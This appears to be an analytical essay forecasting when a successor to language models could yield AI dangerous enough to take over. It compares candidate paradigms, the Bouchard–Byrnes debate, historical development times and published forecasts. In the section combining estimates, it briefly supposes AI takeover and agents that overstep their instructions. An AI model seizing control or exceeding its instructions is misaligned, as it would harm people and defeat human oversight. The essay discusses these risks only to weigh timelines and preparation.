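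World models can partly avoid the shortage by learning from video. Meta trained its world model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. It then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to plan how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Those are simple tasks, and video can't show how heavy or slippery something is. The result is still good evidence that a successor can learn much of what it needs from data that people recorded for other reasons.

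For systems that learn from experience, practice environments matter more than text. DeepMind's first AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could generate as much experience as it needed. A system like Silver's could practise in a similar way in the environments that companies have built for programming and mathematics, but these cover only work that a computer can mark.

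### Training software and tests

The most valuable software is automatic differentiation, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter a network's error. Programming tools such as PyTorch do this for any network a researcher can express as a series of smooth calculations. That covers almost everything LeCun and Silver are likely to try. Brains probably don't learn by calculating errors backwards through the whole network, so a brain-like method might have no use for automatic differentiation, though it could still use the same tools for ordinary arithmetic.

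Code tuned for speed carries over less well, because much of it is written for one operation in the transformer. A new design will be slow until somebody writes fast code for it, a problem that capsule networks had. AI agents that write code should shorten this delay.

How soon today's tests became useful would depend on the kind of successor. One that reads text and uses a computer could attempt METR's tasks, FrontierMath and the cyber ranges immediately, and developers could see where it beat a language model. A brain-like system that had to learn as a child does would fail nearly all of them until late in its development, so the tests would do little to help developers tell promising designs from hopeless ones and would give outsiders little warning.

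### Five kinds of successor compared

The entries below are judgements based on the reasons above, and a surprising design could upset any of them.

| Successor | Chips and data centres | Researchers and engineers | Data and ways to produce it | Software and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to language models, such as memory or continual learning | Nearly all. Learning separately in each copy could make them costly to run | Nearly all, at once | Nearly all, and the trained model itself | Nearly all |
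| World models such as LeCun's | Most, since these are still large networks. V-JEPA 2 is itself a transformer | Most, after learning about video and robots | Text helps little, video a lot. Robot data is scarce | Most of the software but few of the tests |
| Learning from experience | Most. Some simulators need ordinary processors instead of GPUs | Most, especially people who work on reinforcement learning | Scored tasks and simulators. Text only if the design allows imitation | Most of the software, and tests that give a score |
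| Program search and neuro-symbolic systems | Part. A network can guide the search on GPUs, but checking many programs suits ordinary processors | Some. The work also needs experts in logic and programming languages | Code, proofs and puzzles. Other text mostly helps the guiding network | Puzzle and mathematics tests at once, training software for the network only |
| Brain-like learning | Either barely necessary, if Byrnes is right, or badly suited, if scattered connections are essential | Few at first, then many engineers | Little at first, then text as reading matter | Basic tools at once, tests only late |

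The successors most similar to language models can use the most existing compute, people and data. Lindy's law also suggests they will arrive soonest, because they resemble recent breakthroughs. If the missing piece is small, people will probably find it quickly and have nearly everything they need to develop it. If it is as fundamental as deep learning, they may have to wait longer for the idea and then build more of the equipment. A forecaster who treats the time to find the idea and the time to develop it as unrelated will therefore understate the chance of both a very short and a very long wait.

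Brain-like learning is the main exception. In Byrnes's version, it would need almost none of the compute, people and data that carry over, so even if the idea took a long time to find, development could then be very quick. In the version his critics describe, it would need thousands of chips that suit it badly, and the designers of those chips would be working on the wrong problem until somebody found the idea.

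## From a new idea to a dangerous system

The start and end of the development time, from the key idea to a dangerous system, are both hard to date. A key idea usually looks like one proposal among hundreds until somebody makes it work. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to take over, so people in this debate usually measure up to AGI or superintelligence. Byrnes defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

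The time earlier ideas took to mature is a poor guide to how long a new one will take unless we know what caused the delays. If an idea took thirty years because it needed faster computers, and the computers the next idea needs already exist, then thirty years is a bad forecast.

### The exchange between Bouchard and Byrnes

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) gave one reason to doubt that a new paradigm could go from conception to working AGI in seven years. The human brain may perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, as much as one of the world's top three supercomputers. A large company could afford such a machine, but most researchers with an unproven idea couldn't. Bouchard's figure is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, yet about a thousand H100 chips would match it at their rated speed.

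Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody in 2018 had described an approach to AI that existed in a paper or two and that almost nobody took seriously. This person predicted that within seven years, people would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and write 40,000 papers about it. The best AI of 2018 couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds, but the new systems would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is what happened with language models, but Byrnes thought that Bouchard would have called the prediction extremely unlikely too.

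Bouchard answered that the example fails whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, the path from the first proof of concept to AGI will still take 9 to 14 years, because seven years had already passed and most people who expected AGI soon thought it would take another two to seven. If they don't, the example shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, which Bouchard had never denied.

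This is a good reply to anyone who thinks seven years is the likely figure, but Byrnes said he wasn't claiming that. He agreed that development might well take longer, and asked why Bouchard thought seven years or less was so unlikely. Byrnes would start at about 50-50, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

Bouchard then conceded that the estimate was an intuition from watching AI progress, and gave examples of slower progress, such as the 41 years between backpropagation and AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest. Bouchard also argued that unusual ideas can't get funding, so whoever wrote the crucial paper may now be working on a language model for a McDonald's drive-through. This worry was reasonable in October 2025, but within a year LeCun and Silver had each raised about a billion dollars.

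Another commenter, titotal, doubted that today's tools would help much, since engineers have tuned them for the current kind of AI. He compared the idea to expecting the work that went into Google searches to have made language models instantaneous. Byrnes agreed that only some of the tools would be useful, but he thought that general software for running programs across many machines, built in the early 2010s for other purposes, had sped up deep learning.

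Late in the exchange, it became clear that Byrnes and Bouchard had been timing different intervals. Byrnes objected to the word "conception" because the right idea may have appeared ten or more years ago, in one of the many lines of research that are obscure because they don't do anything impressive yet. Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" Byrnes agreed that it takes far more than seven years to get from the first obscure paper in a line of research to superintelligence. He was disputing the time it takes from the last obscure paper, after which the work is too impressive to stay obscure.

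Byrnes said that "under 0.1%" was far too confident, and that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had said "under 20%". Bouchard pointed out that the 0.1% was the overall chance of AGI by 2032, and that the post had also called the development step "extremely unlikely" but had given no number for it. How the two probabilities are related depends on whether somebody has already had the right idea, which Bouchard called basically unknowable.

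This answer undermines Bouchard's own estimate of less than 0.1%. For a new paradigm to produce AGI by 2032, somebody must have the idea in time, and development must then finish in time. If development has a 20% chance of finishing in time, the overall chance stays below 0.1% only if the chance of having the idea in time is below 0.5%. Someone who considers that chance unknowable can't assume it is so small. The estimate therefore depends on fast development being nearly impossible, and Bouchard's main support for that is an intuition.

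A 0.1% chance of development within seven years would also require a surprisingly precise forecast. Suppose the median is 20 years, and that taking half as long is as likely as taking twice as long. The forecaster would then have to be 80% sure that development will take between 13 and 31 years. If the chance of development within seven years were 20%, the 80% range would be 4 to 99 years, which better reflects how uncertain the timing is.

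The exchange didn't change Bouchard's overall estimate. Three weeks later, Bouchard still put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand (*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, 2025).

### What the earlier delays consisted of

The cases that people cite range from 5 years to 73.

| From | To | Years | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | ChatGPT (2022) | 5 | Computing power, text, engineering, and training from human feedback |
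| First GPT (2018) | GPT-5 (2025) | 7 | The same, plus training to reason at length |
| Backpropagation (1970) | AlexNet (2012) | 42 | Neglect until 1986, then slow computers and too few labelled pictures |
| First artificial neurons (1943) | AlphaGo (2016) | 73 | Nearly everything, including several more ideas |

Bouchard dates AlexNet to 2011, and so counts 41 years between it and the invention of backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the method in 1970 without neural networks in mind, and most neural network researchers learned of it only from the 1986 paper that popularised it. After that, the main obstacle was equipment. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, would have needed more than eight years even at its peak speed, while one H100 chip could do it in under ten minutes. AlexNet also needed more than a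 million labelled photographs, which came from ImageNet, a collection that dates only from 2009.

About 26 of the 42 years were mostly spent waiting for things that researchers now have. The other 16 passed because hardly anybody saw what the method was good for, and that could happen again. It may be happening now, if Byrnes is right that the new idea could already exist.

The 73 years from artificial neurons to AlphaGo are a poor guide to development time. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons as simple logical switches. They had no method for training a network of them, and no general-purpose electronic computer existed. AlphaGo also depended on backpropagation, reinforcement learning and a 2006 method for searching through possible moves. Most of the gap was therefore time spent looking for further ideas. A forecaster who counts it as development time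 and then adds time for finding new ideas counts the same years twice.

The need for more computation explains much of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 10,000 times as much computation as training the largest model in the 2017 transformer paper. ChatGPT also used a separate idea, training from human feedback, but researchers had already demonstrated it on games and simulated robots in 2017.

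xAI is a better test of how long the engineering alone takes, because the company started after the ideas were public. Elon Musk announced it in July 2023, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 was competing with the best models of the day. Those 19 months included setting up a data centre with 100,000 chips. xAI's engineers had done similar work elsewhere and knew it would succeed, so a team developing a new paradigm couldn't go as fast. But a successor that resembles language models could plausibly need only a few years of engineering, plus however long it takes to find any further ideas.

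These cases make development look quicker than it is, for two reasons. They end at ChatGPT, GPT-5, AlexNet or AlphaGo, none of which is AGI, so they cover only part of the way there. They are also all successes, because an idea that people have pursued for fifty years without result has no end date and never gets into such a table. One of Bouchard's scenarios, copying a brain into a computer in full detail, shows how slowly a known idea can develop. Neuroscientists have long understood the plan, but in a 2025 survey they guessed that it would be achieved in about 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

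### LeCun's and Sutton's estimates

Bouchard thought a fairer comparison was how long researchers with a plan for AGI expect it to take. LeCun set out his plan in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. By Bouchard's account, LeCun said in a 2024 interview that reaching human-level AI this way would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which would be at least 12 years after the paper. Sutton and his colleagues also published *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* in 2022. In a 2024 interview, Sutton gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030, eight years after the plan. Bouchard notes that Sutton may have meant only the theory, not a working system.

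Bouchard treats both figures as goals and expects progress to be slower. LeCun has told people to distrust anyone, including him, who claims to have the secret of AGI and to be able to deliver it in ten years. Sutton said of 2030 that "we probably won't succeed". AI researchers have also often been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but it didn't.

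Byrnes replied that researchers also overestimate how long advances will take. Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later. Anyone who concluded from earlier failures that aeroplanes were far off would have been right every year until 1903. Byrnes also pointed out that Sutton doesn't seem to find AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely, so quoting him doesn't help Bouchard. LeCun's estimate helps more, because it is evidence against seven years as a typical figure from someone with good reason to be optimistic about his own plan. But "at least 12 years" from 2022 means 2034 or later, which doesn't by itself make dangerous AI two decades away.

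### The case for very fast development

Byrnes's own view is much more extreme than his argument with Bouchard required. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take at most two years and perhaps almost no time. The research might take 0 to 30 person-years, at most two years' work for 15 people. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which by his account puts the same step at millions of person-years. *AI 2027* also predicts rapid change, but only because AI systems do more and more of the work.

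His timeline starts only once a new approach is good enough to help with AI research, open up large new markets, or at least look intelligent. He expects most of the effort to go into reaching that point. Until then, the approach would resemble probabilistic programming today, which has keen supporters and a few commercial uses, though most people in AI ignore it.

Byrnes expects that little work will be needed after the threshold because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. His evidence is the cortex. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and people can learn to run a restaurant without a new one. Byrnes says that people who think in terms of language models imagine a project for each new skill, such as collecting restaurant owners' emails for training or building a simulated restaurant. He thinks an AI with the right core would learn the job as a person does,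 without those projects.

Another reason is that a brain-like system would have to reach human understanding without copying people. Copying what people have written makes a language model useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits the model to roughly what people already know. Anything that could stop a brain-like system from surpassing people would probably have stopped it from understanding as much as they do. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to beat everyone.

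He also thinks that once a machine works the way people do, it will be easy to make it surpass them. Developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. He expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, and wouldn't rule out a single run passing both his threshold and superintelligence within the same week.

### Objections and replies

The critic who disputed Byrnes's account of imitation also disputes his use of AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from weak human play to the best human play. The critic estimates that AlphaZero took perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond any human. The critic expects progress to be slower in AI generally, with each tenfold increase in computation adding only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once AI matches top people.

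The climb from human-level to strongly superhuman AI could take weeks or years, depending on how much computation the first human-level system needs. If strongly superhuman means three standard deviations above the best person, as the critic suggests, reaching it takes about 300 times as much computation as matching the best person. If human level takes 2 × 10²² operations, as Byrnes estimates, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴. That is less than a third of what GPT-4 used, and a large company could do it immediately. If human level takes a thousand human lifetimes of computation, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as the critic estimates, the total is nearly 200 times the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated. Closing that gap would take between two and three years if companies' computation grows 2.5-fold and efficiency triples each year, or nearly six years if efficiency stops improving.

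That also answers a challenge from Byrnes, who said that anyone who expects a gradual change must name a bottleneck that would keep an already impressive system from reaching superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't think of one. The critic's candidate is this slow gain in efficiency, which is plausible, though no one knows how inefficient a first brain-like version would be.

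Other objections concern the brain's complexity. The critic says that a 30-page guide could also explain the core of a modern language model, but reaching today's models still took years of research. Another commenter argued that if evolution built the brain's method from many separately useful innovations, early versions of an artificial one should partly work. Byrnes agreed that there will be poor early versions, but he claims that a version missing any essential part won't do anything language models can't already do, so nobody will be impressed until the work is almost finished.

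The commenter then asked why there couldn't be a lot of work before the threshold and a lot more after it. A third participant supported Byrnes with an analogy. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The comparison works if researchers copy the brain, but not for LeCun's or Silver's approach, where each design has to be useful enough to justify the next. Byrnes allows that an early version might already be earning money in robotics.

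The critic also expects developers to combine a half-finished successor with language models, and expects the combination to improve gradually, continuing the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that this would work. He thinks that as long as a system learns by imitation, it will do no better than a language model and probably worse. His claim concerns only what happens after a system does better. This makes his position hard to test, because a combination would count against him only after it had succeeded.

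Byrnes's own analogy also poses a problem for his argument. He compared language models to the older Go programs and their successor to AlphaGo, though he called the analogy imperfect. The critic pointed out that the older programs played quite well, so the analogy implies that language models will do a large share of human work before a successor overtakes them, and that overtaking them will take a year or two and enormous computing power.

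Byrnes gives another exception to the claim that profitable technologies seldom leap forward. Nuclear chain reactions went from an idea in 1933 to a working reactor in 1942, and people couldn't have built one much sooner because they lacked the physics. He suggests that a missing piece of understanding may be holding back AI in the same way. The critic thinks the objection is stronger if it says that a weaker version of the new method would come first and people would start profiting from that.

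Byrnes's estimate of two years is therefore best treated as one end of a range. It depends on the successor being brain-like, needing little computation and gaining nothing from imitation, and people who know the subject well dispute each of these assumptions. But the critic estimates that the change would take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. They disagree about whether the world would have time to react, but neither expects decades to pass between an impressive new method and superintelligence. Anyone who expects development to take that long has to assume that nearly all of the time will be spent in the obscure phase, which may already have begun.

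### How little warning there might be

A long search for a successor to language models feels reassuring because people assume they will notice when it ends, and they will if development is slow and visible. If a successor needs 15 years of public progress before it is dangerous, the absence of such progress today rules out danger from it for about 15 years, but if it needs only two years, the same absence rules out danger for only two.

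Suppose the search for a new idea has a median length of 20 years, with the same chance of success in each year that it continues, and that a dangerous system follows two years after the first impressive results. A dangerous system would then arrive within five years if the impressive results came within three, and the chance of that is about 10%, even if there is no sign of them today. Anyone who waits for those results before starting preparations that take ten years will have only two years to prepare, whether the results come in 2030 or 2060.

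Byrnes made a similar point to Bouchard. He thinks it is a terrible plan to estimate how long preparation will take and how far away AGI is, then start preparing when the two are equal, because nobody will know either number until it is too late. He prefers to start when a plausible plan for AGI appears, as he did with LeCun's 2022 design. He published a response arguing that the design does not solve the problem of giving such a system safe aims, and he says LeCun has never answered it.

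People who expect gradual development think there would be plenty of warning signs. In Christiano's version of a slow change, the world economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. If the critic is right that somebody with a huge cluster will automate much of AI research first, governments watching the largest data centres might notice. But Byrnes expects the successor to reach superintelligence while its developers are still testing it, in a world that looks much like today's.

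The developers could choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best, and only if one group were far ahead and kept its method secret, since otherwise competitors would catch up while it was testing. But that secrecy would keep outside researchers from examining the system, and the public might not learn that it existed.

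## Combining the estimates into a forecast

The time until a successor to language models becomes dangerous is the search time plus the development time. "Dangerous" here means able to take over, because misuse and agents that overstep their instructions don't require a successor.

### If language models fail

Suppose for now that language models certainly fail, that the search follows Lindy's law, and that development takes *d* years. A dangerous system then arrives within *t* years only if somebody finds the key idea within *t − d* years. For an idea as important as one that appeared *a* years ago:

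*chance within t years = (t − d) / (a + t − d)*

According to Alexander's figures, the transformer is nine years old (*a* = 9), and ChatGPT came five years after it (*d* = 5). ChatGPT wasn't dangerous in this sense, but he argues in Astral Codex Ten that most of those five years went into scaling up, which companies have now done. With these inputs, the chance of a dangerous system within ten years is 5/14, or 36%. The last two rows of the table below replace Lindy's law with the assumption that each idea is equally likely to turn up in any year, with a median wait of nine years.

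| What is missing | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea as deep as the transformer | 36% | 63% | 2040 |
| An idea as deep as deep learning | 24% | 48% | 2047 |
| An idea as deep as the multi-layer perceptron | 8% | 20% | 2090 |
| One idea, equally likely in any year | 32% | 69% | 2040 |
| Two such ideas, one after the other | 6% | 32% | 2053 |

These numbers are illustrations, and every input is open to dispute. They are still useful for working out what someone has to believe to forecast that dangerous AI is decades away.

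Under Lindy's law the median is *a + d* years away. If the missing idea is as deep as the transformer, the median reaches 20 years when development takes 11 years or more. If the idea is as deep as deep learning, four years of development is enough. If two transformer-sized ideas are needed in sequence, the median is at least 20 years away however long development takes. So a sceptic who thinks that language models were a wrong turn within deep learning, or that two things are missing, can reasonably put the median two decades away.

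It is much harder to get a very low chance for the next ten years. With five years of development, the ten-year chance drops below 5% only if the missing idea is deeper than anything since 1931, which was before anybody had described an artificial neuron. Three transformer-sized ideas in sequence would also do it, at 0.7%. Otherwise development itself has to take nearly ten years:

| Development time | Transformer-sized idea, within 10 and 20 years | Idea as deep as deep learning, within 10 and 20 years |
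|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 47%, 67% | 33%, 53% |
| 5 years | 36%, 63% | 24%, 48% |
| 10 years | 0%, 53% | 0%, 38% |
| 15 years | 0%, 36% | 0%, 24% |
| 41 years | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The bottom row uses Bouchard's count of 41 years between backpropagation and AlexNet. Most of that delay was a wait for computers and data that now exist. If development still takes 41 years, an idea that nobody has found yet can't be dangerous before 2067, and the argument about search times hardly matters.

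The zeros come from treating development time as known, when it is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a transformer-sized idea, the chance of a dangerous system is then 21% within ten years and 45% within twenty. If a forecaster uses the average of those four numbers instead, the ten-year chance falls to 8%, which leaves out most of the early risk, and the twenty-year chance rises to 54%.

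Treating search and development times as unrelated also understates the ten-year chance, because a shallow idea probably comes sooner and can use more of what companies have built. With possible development times of 2, 5 and 15 years, the chance is 18% if all nine combinations of depth and development time are equally likely. It is 24% if the shallowest idea always takes 2 years to develop, the middle one 5 and the deepest 15.

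The search may be faster or slower than Lindy's law suggests. If AI tools cut it to 60% of its length, the 36% in the first row rises to 48%. If a collapse in funding doubles its length, the 36% falls to 22%. The next breakthrough as large as the transformer may also fail to supply what is missing. If each such breakthrough has an even chance of supplying it, the constant-rate forecast for a single idea drops from 32% to 18% within ten years, and from 69% to 44% within twenty.

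Someone with no opinion about the depth of the missing idea might weight the three depths equally. Assuming five years of development, this gives a 22% chance of dangerous AI within ten years, a 44% chance within twenty, and a median of 2051. So a forecast can have a median 25 years away and still include more than a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI by 2036.

### Adding the chance that they succeed

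Few sceptics are certain of step 1. Let *p* be the chance that language models suffice after all. The overall forecast is then an average of two:

*total = p × (chance if they suffice) + (1 − p) × (chance if they fail)*

Suppose dangerous AI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if language models suffice, and a 36% chance if they don't and a transformer-sized gap remains. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely would forecast 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 36%, or 48%. Becoming certain that language models will fail would lower that forecast by 12 percentage points, to 36%.

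It is worth more to somebody who thinks the gap is deep:

| Chance that language models suffice | Successor as deep as the transformer | As deep as deep learning | As deep as the multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 42% | 34% |
| 20% | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 5% | 37% | 26% | 10% |
| 0% | 36% | 24% | 8% |

In the right-hand column, a person who is 80% sure of step 1 puts the ten-year risk at 18%, and 12 of those 18 percentage points come from the chance that step 1 is wrong about language models. The further off someone thinks a successor is, the larger the share of their near-term risk that comes from this chance.

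Alexander would reject the split. He argues that the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from language models even if they are going to stall, because laboratories will then try the proposals they already have, and the new paradigm will probably start where the old one stopped and improve at the same rate. If he is right, the two chances in the formula are almost equal and step 1 hardly affects the date. But his argument requires the missing idea to be among the existing proposals. That is a much stronger claim than his estimate from Lindy's law, which gives a median wait of nine years, and he offers less support for it.

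### What forecasters have published

Published forecasts are hard to compare with these numbers, because the forecasters define the event differently and most don't assume that language models fail.

Byrnes does assume it. In June 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* put superintelligence "probably" 5 to 25 years away, so roughly 2030 to 2050. The commenter on his post who estimated the cost of a lifetime of brain computation gave AGI around a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if progress fizzles. That is close to the 22% from equal weights, though this may well be a coincidence, since the commenter reasoned from the falling cost of computation. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 estimate was much lower, at 3% to 10% within 10 to 15 years.

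Bouchard's estimate is lower still. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* kept the earlier figure for 2032 and, in an edit of 28 November 2025, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at significantly under 0.02%. The main evidence is how slowly AI learns. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional needs 23 years of practice, which means the human learns more than 2,500 times faster.

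This is good evidence that something is missing, which supports step 1, but it is weak evidence about how soon somebody will supply it. Bouchard could still reach a tiny probability by multiplying, because AGI may require solving several problems by the deadline. If five independent problems each had an 18% chance of being solved by then, the chance of solving all five would be about 0.02%. But the problems in the post don't look independent. A method that learned as fast as a person would also do much to fix the shortage of data and the inability to adapt, which Bouchard lists separately.

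Bouchard also writes that nobody has any idea when researchers will get AI to learn properly from video, and would not have objected to people who said the same about AGI. But that uncertainty is a reason to spread the forecast over a wide range of dates, which rules out giving the next nine years almost no probability.

The best-known long forecast from inside the field is based on revenue growth and doesn't depend on language models failing. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance of it within ten. He estimates that people around the world earn some $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, then uses Nvidia's sales as a guide to when AI revenue will reach that level. Sales would get there in seven or eight years if they kept growing by the same percentage each year,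 but would take centuries if they kept growing by the same dollar amount, as they had since early 2023. He chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time sales double. His precedent is the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

As a check, he compares the computing power of chips with that of human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computation of all human brains, assuming each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. He thinks AI will need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, so this also points to the 2040s.

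The slowdown Erdil expected hasn't come yet. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, according to Fortune. Annualized sales rose by about $50 billion a quarter over that year, compared with the $20 billion a quarter he had observed. This is close to the fast path, to which he gave a 30% chance. Sales still need almost six more doublings to reach $20 trillion, so growth has plenty of time to slow, but someone using his method today should get an earlier date than he did.

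The latest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert forecast AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, forecast it by 2047. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%. Among the surveys, this one most strongly supports a long median timeline.

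Forecasts on Metaculus are much earlier, and they keep changing. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in July 2031 at the start of 2025, and in November 2033 a year later. In July 2026, the date on the Metaculus question list was October 2032. According to 80,000 Hours, people had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would make models good at everything else, and they became more pessimistic during 2025 when it didn't. It says that new models that could work alone for longer had reversed the mood by February 2026. 80,000 Hours suspects that both swings were larger than the changes in the technology justified.

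| Forecaster | What has to happen | Made | Assumes language models fail? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, *Foom & Doom 1* | Superintelligence | June 2025 | Yes | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Commenter on Byrnes's post | AGI | After June 2025 | Yes, that progress fizzles | About 20% within 10 years |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI | 2023 | Expects it, without certainty | 3% to 10% within 10 to 15 years, median about 2075 |
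| Bouchard | AGI that learns as fast as people | November 2025 | Argues for it | Under 0.02% before the end of 2034 |
| Erdil | Automation of all remote work | April 2025 | No | Median about 2045, 30% within 10 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | April–May 2026 | No | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | No | October 2032 |
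| Ord, Forethought | AI that could take over and doubles the pace of science | 2026 | No | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, quoted by Ord | AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work | 2026 | No | Median 2030, 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |

Most forecasters who don't assume that language models will fail would presumably give later dates if they did assume it. If Erdil expects success with language models to bring the date forward, the probability he gives for the next ten years must be below 30% in the case where they fail. But his forecast isn't evidence that failure would cause a delay, because he reached 2045 without assuming failure.

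Forecasters' estimates have also moved closer together. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, the median estimates for when 99% of remote jobs would be automated were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Erdil has since moved his estimate for a similar milestone from the 2060s to 2045, while Kokotajlo's dates have moved a few years later.

Investors also make forecasts. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* includes a passage whose writer looked for AGI in every available analyst report and didn't find it. Even the optimistic analysts expected office workers to use spreadsheets more efficiently and chatbots to take over customer service. This is evidence against a confident forecast of early AGI, but much weaker evidence against a 20% chance of it. Such a chance would be hard to detect in share prices, particularly as shares wouldn't be worth much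 after an AI takeover.

### Ord's case for a broad forecast

In "Broad Timelines", Ord advises people to stop asking whether timelines are short or long. He thinks almost everybody should spread their probability widely, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that the others have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly. Second, most of those well-informed people have wide forecasts themselves. Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. A reader of the essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's interval for superintelligence, a higher bar than the one in the table, runs from 2027 to 2195.

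Wide forecasts explain some of the apparent disagreement. People who worry about AI emphasize that it could transform the world in a few years, while those with more conservative views emphasize that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord's forecast includes both possibilities. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of AI as good as top experts during the present US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

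The first reason has a weakness. Disagreement should widen a forecast only to the extent that the people who disagree are equally good judges, and AI forecasters share data, friends and moods, as the swings on Metaculus suggest. Bouchard refuses to copy other people's numbers for a similar reason, and objects that many believers in early AGI don't know what most experts think. But Bouchard's forecast is an outlier among sceptics too. By Bouchard's account, the median dates of experts and superforecasters lie past 2045, which is compatible with a 10% or 20% chance by 2035 but doesn't support a figure near 0.02%.

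### From a distant date to doing nothing

The last step of the argument, that there is no need to prepare now, depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when dangerous AI arrives. In the row for an idea as deep as deep learning, the median is 2047, which counts as a long timeline by the definition used here. In that row, if preparations take ten years and start today, there is a 24% chance that they finish too late. The chance rises to 38% if they start in five years and to 48% if they start in ten.

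Ord warns against two mistakes that he expects politicians to make. The first is to hear that the experts are uncertain and pick the most convenient credible date. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. He thinks it probably won't until the events have begun, and by then only crude, hasty measures will be possible.

Someone told Byrnes that AI was not guaranteed to keep advancing. He agreed, but said that a guarantee was the wrong threshold. People who call worry about AI a Pascal's wager mean that it rests on a tiny chance of disaster. Every forecast in the table except Bouchard's, which stops at 2034, gives more than a tiny chance over the next 25 years.

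He also thinks the exact date matters less than people suppose. In *Foom & Doom 1* he complains that many people believe either that language models will become AGI within a couple of years or that AGI is stupid hype. He says AGI would still call for urgent planning if it were 25 years away, as climate change, infrastructure and retirement do. He estimates that he would be much more likely to die from superintelligence than from all other causes combined. That estimate depends on his very pessimistic view of what such an AI would do, but the comparison with retirement planning doesn't.

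There is a reasonable case for delaying some kinds of work. Nobody knows what will succeed language models, so researchers might spend ten years making the wrong sort of system safe, and better tools may make the same research easier later. Ord accepts part of this. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he expects different politicians, perhaps different leading companies, and possibly a China with its own advanced chip industry, so he is less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world. But this is a reason to choose preparations that would still be useful after such changes, such as training researchers and building institutions, which also take a long time.

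It is harder to decide how to divide the effort, and people who agree about nearly everything else disagree on this. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for them. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He gives an example from his own work, writing books. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that when somebody's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

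One reader of the essay replied that most people should concentrate on early dates anyway. The reader argued that each person does more good now because few are working on the problem, that a world resembling the present one is easier to plan for, and that an early arrival is more dangerous. The reader added that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early.

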